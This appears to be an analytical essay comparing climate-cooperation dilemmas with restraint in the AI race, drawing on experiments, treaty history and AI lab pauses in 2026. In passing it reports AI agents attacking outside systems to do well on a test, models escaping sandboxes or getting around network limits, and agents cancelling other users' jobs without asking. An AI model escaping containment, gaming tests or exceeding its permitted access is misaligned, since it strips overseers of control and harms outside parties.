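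The paper's title overstates the finding about laggards. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, equivalent to a rise from a 50 to a 57 per cent chance. That result was exploratory and barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the model that ignored first-round choices. After both players had chosen Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with leaders taking more risks than laggards. However, leaders had often got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so habit may explain some of this.

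The rules also gave laggards unusual protection, because only a winner could suffer the setback. A laggard could gamble on catching up and lose nothing extra if the attempt failed. If an AI catastrophe harmed everyone, a laggard would have as much to lose as the leader. Roussel and colleagues' formulas predict that a laggard may gamble even then, but this experiment did not test that.

### Role-playing the race

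*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer but much less controlled exercise called Intelligence Rising. Teams of usually two or three people play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. The teams divide their research effort between capability and safety, negotiate, and can spy on or attack one another. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

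Three facilitators looked back on 43 games from 2020 to 2024. In almost all of them, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, and in those that did, at least one party usually cheated. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early and built trust before agreeing to strict inspections.

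The players knew about the risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and players in company roles often lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves. The games are therefore some evidence that people can understand a danger, talk about it often and still race.

The games are weak evidence about how often that would happen. The facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They also gave the teams conditions for victory, so the prize was part of the rules. When a treaty existed, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it wanted to cheat, which may have suggested cheating to some players. Players in an afternoon's game also don't have to live with the disaster, so a last-minute gamble is more attractive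 to them than it would be to a real government.

### AI agents that share a resource

Researchers can now run such experiments without people, using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. Many agents may draw on the same budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study tested up to five leading models on 77 scenarios in four settings.

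In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers needed more computing than their shared overnight budget allowed. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not. In another setting, groups ordered food or booked trips, and one member had a particular request. The single agent met the request about twice as often as teams of agents.

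Selfishness explains only part of this. As the computing teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents in the booking groups often paid before reading a message that would have changed the order. Some GPT and Qwen agents did cancel or shrink other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, but those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference.

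The remedies also seem to address confusion more than free riding. When four programmers' agents shared a testing system, the teams achieved about 80 per cent of the best result. When the researchers added a leader, told everyone the order of priority and had the leader drop the least important job, the teams reached 97 per cent, better than the single agent, without any need for punishment. AI agents are trained to follow instructions, whereas a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not give way merely because someone had announced an order of priority. We can therefore learn much more from the experiment about how people should set up agents than about how rival companies would behave.

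AI agents can also differ from people in simple situations. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a tip about the route, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Their average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95. They were not in a trap, since any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching on its own. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the emptier road, so a researcher who used the agents as substitutes for people would have got the wrong answer.

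### From students to states

Cooperation is easier in the laboratory than in the world for several reasons. Students believe in the catastrophe because the experimenter will take their money, whereas governments can dispute the science. Students also decide only for themselves, while a government may have to compensate coal miners and win elections. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016) partly removed this second difference by letting some of its 630 students elect representatives to play a collective-risk game for them. Voters tended to favour representatives who paid little and left fairer players to make up the difference.

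Other differences should make cooperation easier for states. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and threaten trade sanctions, while the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment had one round of promises. A country also has far more to lose than €20, and its leaders may think harder before deciding. Nobody knows the net effect of all these differences, so we can infer almost nothing about the chances of a climate treaty or an AI pause from success rates such as five groups in ten.

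Comparisons between treatments are more useful, because the stakes and the kind of player stay the same. On that basis, the threshold experiments deserve the most weight. They support the claim that people respond to a known danger when their own restraint makes a noticeable difference to it, and often fail to when it does not. This probably applies to governments too, because they face the same incentives. The AI race experiment deserves less weight, because its planned hypotheses failed and its main findings came from looking through the data afterwards.

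### Separating fear from the prize

Players in the climate games face a shared danger but don't compete for a prize, while players in the AI race experiment compete for a fixed prize and only the winner is in danger. Neither kind of experiment can therefore show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain people who are also competing to win.

A modified version of the race could isolate the effect of competition. Each Unsafe choice by either player would raise the chance that both lose everything, up to 10 per cent for some pairs and 90 per cent for others. At each level, half the pairs would compete for 100 points as before. In the other half, each player would get 50 points whoever was ahead. Average earnings before any disaster would be the same in both halves, so only the contest would differ.

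| | Effect of greater danger without a prize | Effect of greater danger with a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Fear restrains people even in a contest | Far fewer Unsafe choices | Far fewer Unsafe choices |
| The prize overrides fear | Far fewer Unsafe choices | Little change |
| Fear alone is not enough | Little change | Little change |

The last row would not show whether players were greedy or merely distrustful. To find out, the researchers could sometimes let one player see the other's choice before deciding. A player who chooses Safe after seeing the other choose Safe only needed reassurance, as in a trust dilemma. One who still chooses Unsafe is giving in to temptation, and better information about rivals would not help. The same experiment would show whether laggards still gamble when they share the loss.

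A level of danger between the two would be worth adding. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk, but by only 21 points if the risk is 25 per cent. The prize also accounts for a smaller share of the reduction at the lower risk, so an experiment with a single level of danger could easily give the wrong impression of how much the prize matters.

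## Do states cut emissions only if others do?

Climate diplomacy has three times come close to an experiment in how states respond when one of them drops out. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, and in 2017 and again in 2025 it announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement.

These exits test only whether governments restrain themselves because others do, as in a trust dilemma or a repeated game. Only governments of that kind should relax their policies when the Americans leave. A free rider has no need to match its neighbours, as Kennard and Schnakenberg pointed out, and if the groups that stand to lose at home decide policy, the next election there should matter more than an American exit.

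### After the American exits

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, and four months later the other countries agreed in Bonn to go on without the United States. The European Union ratified the treaty in 2002 and opened a carbon market in 2005, which imposed costs on European industry that American competitors did not face.

The exit still weakened the treaty. Kyoto could take effect only if countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of industrial countries' 1990 emissions ratified it. The United States had produced 36 per cent, so without it Russia, with 17 per cent, could block the treaty alone. Negotiators nearly doubled the amount of forest carbon that Russia could count towards its target, and Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Russia was using its leverage to win concessions rather than retaliating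 against the Americans.

Australia's government refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, partly because the United States and developing countries were not bound by its emissions limits. Kevin Rudd ratified it on his first day as prime minister in December 2007, although the American position had not changed. The election therefore seems to have mattered more than what other countries did.

Canada and the EU are better evidence that states wait for others to act. In 2010 Canada adopted the same 2020 target as the United States, a 17 per cent cut from 2005 levels, and said it would adjust the figure to match whatever Congress enacted. The EU promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020 whatever other countries did, and by 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It decided that they had not, and kept the lower target. By 2019 its emissions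 were down by about a quarter, so it could have promised more.

No other country left the Paris Agreement after Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the US would withdraw. In September 2020, while he was still president, the European Commission proposed raising the EU's planned emissions cut for 2030 from 40 to 55 per cent, and China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. Both may have expected him to lose that November, but that is a weaker explanation for what happened in 2025, when he had just begun a new term. China then announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, of 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. EU governments agreed to aim for a cut of 90 per cent from 1990 levels by 2040, although credits bought abroad can cover up to five percentage points of that.

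The record is fairly strong evidence against the idea that states make no cuts unless others do. Some states do seem to make their more ambitious cuts conditional on what others do, which would also fit Melnick's finding that climate laws became more common after Joe Biden's victory. The exits are much weaker evidence about whether the remaining states were free riding, since a free rider would have carried on too.

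### Where cooperation stands in December 2026

The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and that month Trump also directed his government to leave the 1992 climate convention. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a group that assesses governments' climate policies, estimates that removing the American pledges adds only 0.06 to 0.07°C to expected warming by 2100. It also finds that collective progress has been stalled for five years, which means the stall began while the United States was in the agreement under a president who supported it.

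The tracker lists Canada and New Zealand, along with the United States, as countries reversing their climate policies. Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025, after the opposition had campaigned against it for years. New Zealand began its reversal under a coalition elected in 2023. Both countries had domestic reasons that predated Trump's return, although his example may have made it easier for them to go further.

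The latest UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without a main agreement, the first to do so since Copenhagen in 2009 (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026, *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal*). The EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected a text without a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels (Carbon Brief, 2026, *COP31*). Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, including a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. Delegates did agree on 36 smaller items (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a goal to get 35 per cent of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035.

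Accounts differ on who caused the failure. Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) relays a New York Times report that a group of oil producers, led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which sides with developing countries, and say that many of those countries would have accepted the text even though it was weak on finance.

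Both accounts can be true, and each seems to fit one of the two disputes. Oil exporters led the resistance in the fight over fossil fuels, which fits the theory of threatened assets. The fight over finance looks more like free riding, because each rich country would rather another one paid.

The collapse did not cancel any pledges, but the pledges are weak. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares them with the Paris goals each year, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints UNEP's latest summary. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025.

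| | Change in emissions from 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| New national pledges, if governments keep them | 11–15% lower |
| Path that keeps warming below 2°C | 24% lower |
| Path that returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it | 45% lower |

Even if countries met all their pledges, including those that depend on help for developing countries, global emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion.

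Keeping the pledges would reduce warming only slightly. Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if every government meets its targets for 2030 and 2035. In a summary of the UNEP report, the climate scientist Rogelj (2026) notes that countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets weaker than their current trend. Barrett's theory predicts weak pledges under a treaty that nobody can enforce. But a government that could not defeat its coal lobby would also make weak pledges, so they are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

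### Fitting games to the emissions record

Banihashemi and colleagues tried to infer which game countries were playing from their emissions between 1850 and 2022. They found that the emissions looked more like the result of free riding than of a failure of trust.

Each of the two blocs in their model has two motives. Greed is what a bloc gains by pressing ahead when the other restrains itself, and fear is the loss it avoids by pressing ahead when the other does too. Either can be negative. If both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only greed is positive, it is chicken, if only fear is positive, it is a stag hunt, and if neither is positive, it is harmony. A fifth game is a simpler prisoner's dilemma in which greed equals fear. Each of the five games has a version with identical blocs and a version with different ones, which makes ten versions.

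The blocs learn from experience rather than calculating an equilibrium. The advantage of pressing ahead is greed times the chance that the other bloc restrains, plus fear times the chance that it presses ahead. Each year the model multiplies a bloc's odds of pressing ahead by e^(learning rate × advantage). Suppose that greed and the learning rate are both 0.2 and the other bloc always restrains. The odds then rise by about 4 per cent a year, and a bloc that starts with a 1 per cent chance of pressing ahead takes about 115 years to reach 50 per cent.

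The model then converts the two blocs' behaviour into tonnes of carbon dioxide at a constant rate. A computer searches for values of greed, fear, learning speed and the other unknowns that reproduce the 173 annual totals. It scores each version of the model by how well it predicts a year's emissions from all the other years, with higher scores for better predictions.

| Version, with unequal blocs | Score |
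|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 158.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with greed equal to fear | 155.9 |
| Stag hunt | 76.6 |
| Harmony | −268.5 |

Chicken is missing from the ranking because two very different sets of values fitted it about equally well. When the researchers tailored the starting assumptions to each set, one scored 159.3 and the other 199.2. They regard these scores as inflated, but the data do not clearly separate chicken from the prisoner's dilemma. The distinction matters because in chicken a state holds back when it expects the other to press ahead.

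The poor scores for harmony and the stag hunt follow almost directly from how the model works. Emissions were low in 1850 because people had few engines, but the model treats this as restraint. In harmony, a bloc never gains by pressing ahead, so emissions could only have fallen. In a stag hunt, they would also have fallen at first unless greed was almost exactly zero, because a bloc does best to restrain itself while the other does. Population and income have grown enormously since 1850, but the model fixes the emissions from each unit of pressing ahead for the whole period, so all the resulting growth in emissions has to be attributed to a change in behaviour.

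The inferred inequality needs similar caution. In the best prisoner's dilemma, one bloc produces 79 per cent of emissions and acts mainly from greed, while the other produces 21 per cent and acts mainly from fear. Banihashemi and colleagues compare the blocs with the global North and South, and note that industrial countries produced about 74 per cent of historical fossil emissions. The match is interesting because the model was given only the world total, but they say it does not validate the comparison. The split changes to 91 and 9 per cent when greed equals fear, and to 54 and 46 per cent in one version of chicken. They also required one bloc to be at least as greedy and at least as quick to learn as the other, so the result that a single bloc leads in both is partly an assumption of the model.

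A world total cannot show how any government responded to another. Banihashemi and colleagues accept that fights within countries may explain individual policies, but argue that free riding still describes the combined result. On that reading, a world of governments captured by coal companies would also count as free riding, so their study can no longer be used to decide between the two views.

### What cheap clean technology changes

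Banihashemi and colleagues expect cheaper clean energy to lower greed, which could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma or even harmony. This has already happened for some emissions cuts. Lithium-ion battery packs and electricity from new solar farms have both become about 90 per cent cheaper since 2010. Where a solar farm is cheaper than a coal plant, a country saves money by building it and doesn't need a treaty to do so.

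But some cuts cost a country more than others. Suppose the earlier country, which bears $2 of the $100 damage from each tonne, can make its first cuts for free, and the cost then rises by $2 a tonne for each further 1 per cent of its emissions, reaching $200 a tonne for the last. The next table shows what happens if technology makes every cut cheaper by the same amount.

| Fall in cost per tonne | Cuts the country makes alone | Cuts that are best for the world | Difference |
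|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | 50% | 49 points |
| $60 | 31% | 80% | 49 points |
| $150 | 76% | 100% | 24 points |
| $200 | 100% | 100% | None |

*The figures are made up for illustration.*

A $60 fall in the cost of cutting emissions leads the country to cut 30 per cent of its emissions without any treaty, which is a large gain for the climate. But the gap between what the country does and what would be best for the world stays the same, because the fall also makes deeper cuts worthwhile for the world. The trap disappears only when even the most expensive cuts cost little.

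The prices of clean technologies have fallen unevenly. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars help with power and road transport, but do much less for cement, long flights or methane from cattle. Solar farms also compete less easily with old coal plants than with new ones, because the owner of an old plant has already paid to build it and compares the price of solar only with the plant's running costs. This may be why clean energy has slowed the growth of emissions more than it has reduced them. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), solar, wind and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand. The project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent this year, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use, but does not yet see a durable decline.

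Competition between states can help cut emissions. A commentary in Project Syndicate suggested in 2022 that a global race to subsidise renewable energy might make clean technology cheap even if climate talks failed. In the worked example near the start, competitors gained by pressing ahead, whereas a country that subsidises battery factories to win export markets gains by doing something that helps cut emissions. Countries that lose this competition may protect their own industries, as the United States did in 2024 with a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, and that protection makes cutting emissions more expensive again.

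Cheap technology also gives a clearer test of the two views, because a government that blocks a money-saving cut probably has a domestic reason. In August 2025 the Trump administration stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete, and a court let work resume a month later. The administration cited national security, but stopping a project after most of the money had been spent is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid the cost of climate policy. If many governments obstruct clean energy that is already cheaper, the domestic view will look stronger. The free-riding view will look stronger if they adopt it quickly but stop once further cuts would cost their own country more than it gains from them.

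Removing carbon dioxide from the air would help test whether free riding or opposition from powerful industries holds governments back. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C requires the world to remove about 320 billion tonnes this century, which would cost $32 trillion at an illustrative $100 a tonne. Unlike a solar farm, a machine that only stores carbon underground earns nothing unless somebody pays for the removal. It also doesn't threaten coal mines or oil fields, and oil companies have some of the skills to build it. Taxpayers might still object to the cost, but if governments leave removal to one another even where no powerful industry opposes it, free riding would be the more natural explanation.

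## Do AI developers and governments hold back only if rivals do?

Many governments have cut emissions without waiting for others. The leading AI companies more often claim that they cannot slow down alone, because a rival would overtake them. By December 2026, several companies had written policies that loosen if a rival is careless, and their leaders had repeatedly asked for a common rule. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed down without such a rule.

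### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company two weeks earlier. No leading lab stopped. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might have delayed it very little.

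The letter's failure looks like a trap but may have been a deadlock. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He thought the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other executives agreed, they would have refused to pause even if all their rivals had been willing to. Amodei was writing three years later, when he had reason to make the decision not to pause look sensible. Even so, the letter's failure is poor evidence that companies wanted to stop and couldn't.

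### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading AI developers have published policies on which safeguards a model must have before they train or release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* have all allowed the developer to relax its safeguards if rivals do less.

| Date | Company | What would loosen the commitment | Wording |
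|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | "a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
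| April 2025 | OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "we may adjust our requirements" |

*OpenAI's wording comes from its announcement of the revised framework.*

The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example where one actor can cause the whole harm. If a rival is already selling a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, a second company that adds safeguards loses customers and protects hardly anyone.

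Under its clause, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards only if it confirmed what the rival had done, judged that loosening them would not meaningfully add to the danger, announced the change, and remained "more protective than the other AI developer". Anthropic promised in 2024 that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the American government to regulate. But its clause had become much easier to use, because an ordinary competitor could now be enough to trigger it. In 2023 the company had imagined loosening its rules in response to something like a rogue state.

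In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if careful companies paused alone, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

These clauses show that companies planned to make their restraint conditional. They are weaker evidence of how companies behave, because such a clause also suits a company that wants the freedom to change its mind for other reasons.

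### Asking for a common rule

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), which relays an article from the US news site Axios.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They expected AI development to accelerate once AI could do AI research, and wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, in case the world needed more time, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

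The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, as 凤凰网科技 reports. These people have great influence over how fast their companies move, so their signatures are good evidence of what they wanted others to believe about the pressure. But what they described as impossible was partly their own decision.

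One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge would matter if the companies are in a trust dilemma. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

By September Altman was talking to staff at a meeting about a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the labs might find it hard to agree. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. His second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside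 systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to do well in a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first of them alone:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
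- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step makes a company easier to check without slowing it down. Amodei left slowing down to the other two steps, and pointed out that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help. Competition law generally treats an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel, so companies have a legitimate reason to ask for a rule instead of agreeing on one among themselves.

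The four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who by then ran one of those labs, was among the supporters (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it would be worthwhile (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*).

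Connor Martin, a national security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, interpreted these statements as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Strictly, that describes a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would do better by not slowing down even if it were sure the other would.

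The endorsements cannot show which game the companies are in. In either game, a company would like everybody to slow down, and so would say yes to Amodei. A company that had no intention of slowing down could also say yes, since it lost nothing by agreeing.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed on four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

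- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their makers intended), and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all three.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, but it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. As Gan found, an agreement of this kind would not slow the race, because it does not limit speed.

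None of the listed terms would free a company from its commitments if a rival broke them. The accord should be self-enforcing for the same reason as the Paris Agreement. A company has little to gain by leaving an accord that requires some auditors but lets it develop AI as fast as it likes. The signatories disagreed on whether the accord was enough. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks thought it showed that the companies were accepting responsibility, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On the same day, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

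### What Washington and Beijing did

Governments have been quite willing to restrict AI products without waiting for rivals to do the same. From August 2023, China required companies to assess the security of chatbots offered to the public, but it exempted research and systems that the public could not use. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before either the United States or China had anything similar. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and that Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public until the government relented.

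None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. Regulating products but not speed makes sense if governments face a multipolar trap over speed but not over products. A government that keeps a dangerous chatbot away from its citizens gets most of the benefit itself. If it slows its own AI laboratories, it shares the benefit with every other country and may lose ground to a rival.

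In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander urged the two governments to pursue what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls parallel action, rather than treat the dialogue as a negotiation. Under parallel action, each side tests its models and restrains development for its own reasons, and shares what it learns. Their example is a 2024 joint statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither made this conditional on the other's agreement, because each thought it wise anyway.

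Countries that act in parallel don't have to trust each other, but each will do only what it would have done alone. That is enough to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, since each country probably wants to do this whatever the other does. It would not produce a slowdown in AI development if each government wants to slow down only when the other does too.

Xi visited the United States in September, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But on 2 October, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) that Trump had turned down wider cooperation despite the progress at the summit. The hotline may have survived because it doesn't slow either country's AI development.

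Trump's refusal does not show that he was waiting for China to slow down first. A president who would slow down if China did should at least want to find out whether it would. Basu notes that Trump has treated American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, which suggests that he prefers the race to a mutual slowdown. If so, the United States is in a deadlock while he decides its policy, and better evidence about China would change little.

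AI legislation in the US Congress had largely stalled by December, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change when Democrats took control of both chambers in January. This would resemble climate policy, where domestic elections often seem to have mattered more than what other countries did.

### Companies that slowed down alone

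While their leaders were asking for a common rule, two companies held back without one at least four times.

| Start in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Public release of Claude Mythos | Nine weeks, until it released a version with safeguards |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its most advanced models | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
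| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. It gave only selected organisations access to the model, so that they could repair their systems. This delayed sales but not research, so Anthropic could keep using Mythos to build better models.

OpenAI's pauses affected research. The August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test AI (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) described the pause as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

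The next pause began after an agent got around its sandbox's network limits on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with access to tools, but kept ChatGPT and its service for developers running as usual. It also abandoned the training run that the agent had escaped from and planned to start a new one. On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the end of the pause to 1 October.

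These cases refute the literal claim that no company can slow down alone, because OpenAI stopped twice in two months without any promise from a rival. But both pauses followed accidents in its own laboratory, and OpenAI would have wanted to fix the problem to protect its own computers and reputation, even if it cared nothing about the rest of the world. It was also short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, as Siddiqui reports. Pausing training may therefore have cost OpenAI somewhat less money, if it could use the idle chips to serve customers.

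Anthropic's delay in November is a better test. Amodei described it in a second essay on 30 November and stressed that no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company had moved pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, and would wait longer if it still wasn't satisfied with its safety and security. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability research to safety, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

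Anthropic had something to gain even from this delay. One purpose was to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A thief who copied them would have the product without paying to develop it, so protecting them helps Anthropic's business as well as the public. Amodei also hoped the delay would show legislators how a speed limit could work.

### What the pauses cost, and whether rivals followed

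According to 爱范儿, OpenAI acknowledged that its September pause hurt its competitive position but did not say by how much. Amodei thinks the gap between the leading American companies is usually only a few months. As a rough estimate, a company three months ahead would lose about 12 per cent of its lead in an 11-day pause and nearly half in a six-week delay.

Both figures are upper limits. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which will recover some of the lost time, and OpenAI's staff could presumably prepare experiments while the computers were idle. But a week's delay now loses more progress than it used to. Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled in a year, according to a study by METR, an independent evaluator, cited by 爱范儿. At twice the speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay did before.

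There is little evidence on whether AI developers hold back because their rivals do. In August the technology writer Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed to be "sort of paused", although there was no formal agreement. Anthropic stopped some training that summer and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability. But 北京商报 describes this as a response to Anthropic's own accidents, in which its models had reached real systems during tests. Two companies that each slow down after an accident of their own may look as if they are cooperating, even if neither is responding to the other.

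No other company seems to have stopped training in response to OpenAI's September pause, and there is no good evidence that a rival sped up to exploit it. Either response would be hard to see in 11 days. New products don't reliably show whether training stopped or sped up, because a company may finish training a model months before releasing it.

Anthropic's delay also fits the theory of conditional restraint better than it first appears to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a worried leader may slow down alone until its rival catches up. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as the company that was winning the race. A company that is a few months ahead can delay for six weeks and still lead. None of the pauses so far has lasted longer than such a lead, so none shows what a company would do once further restraint meant falling behind. If Anthropic prolonged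 its delay until a rival had clearly overtaken it, that would be strong evidence against the claim that developers hold back only if others do.

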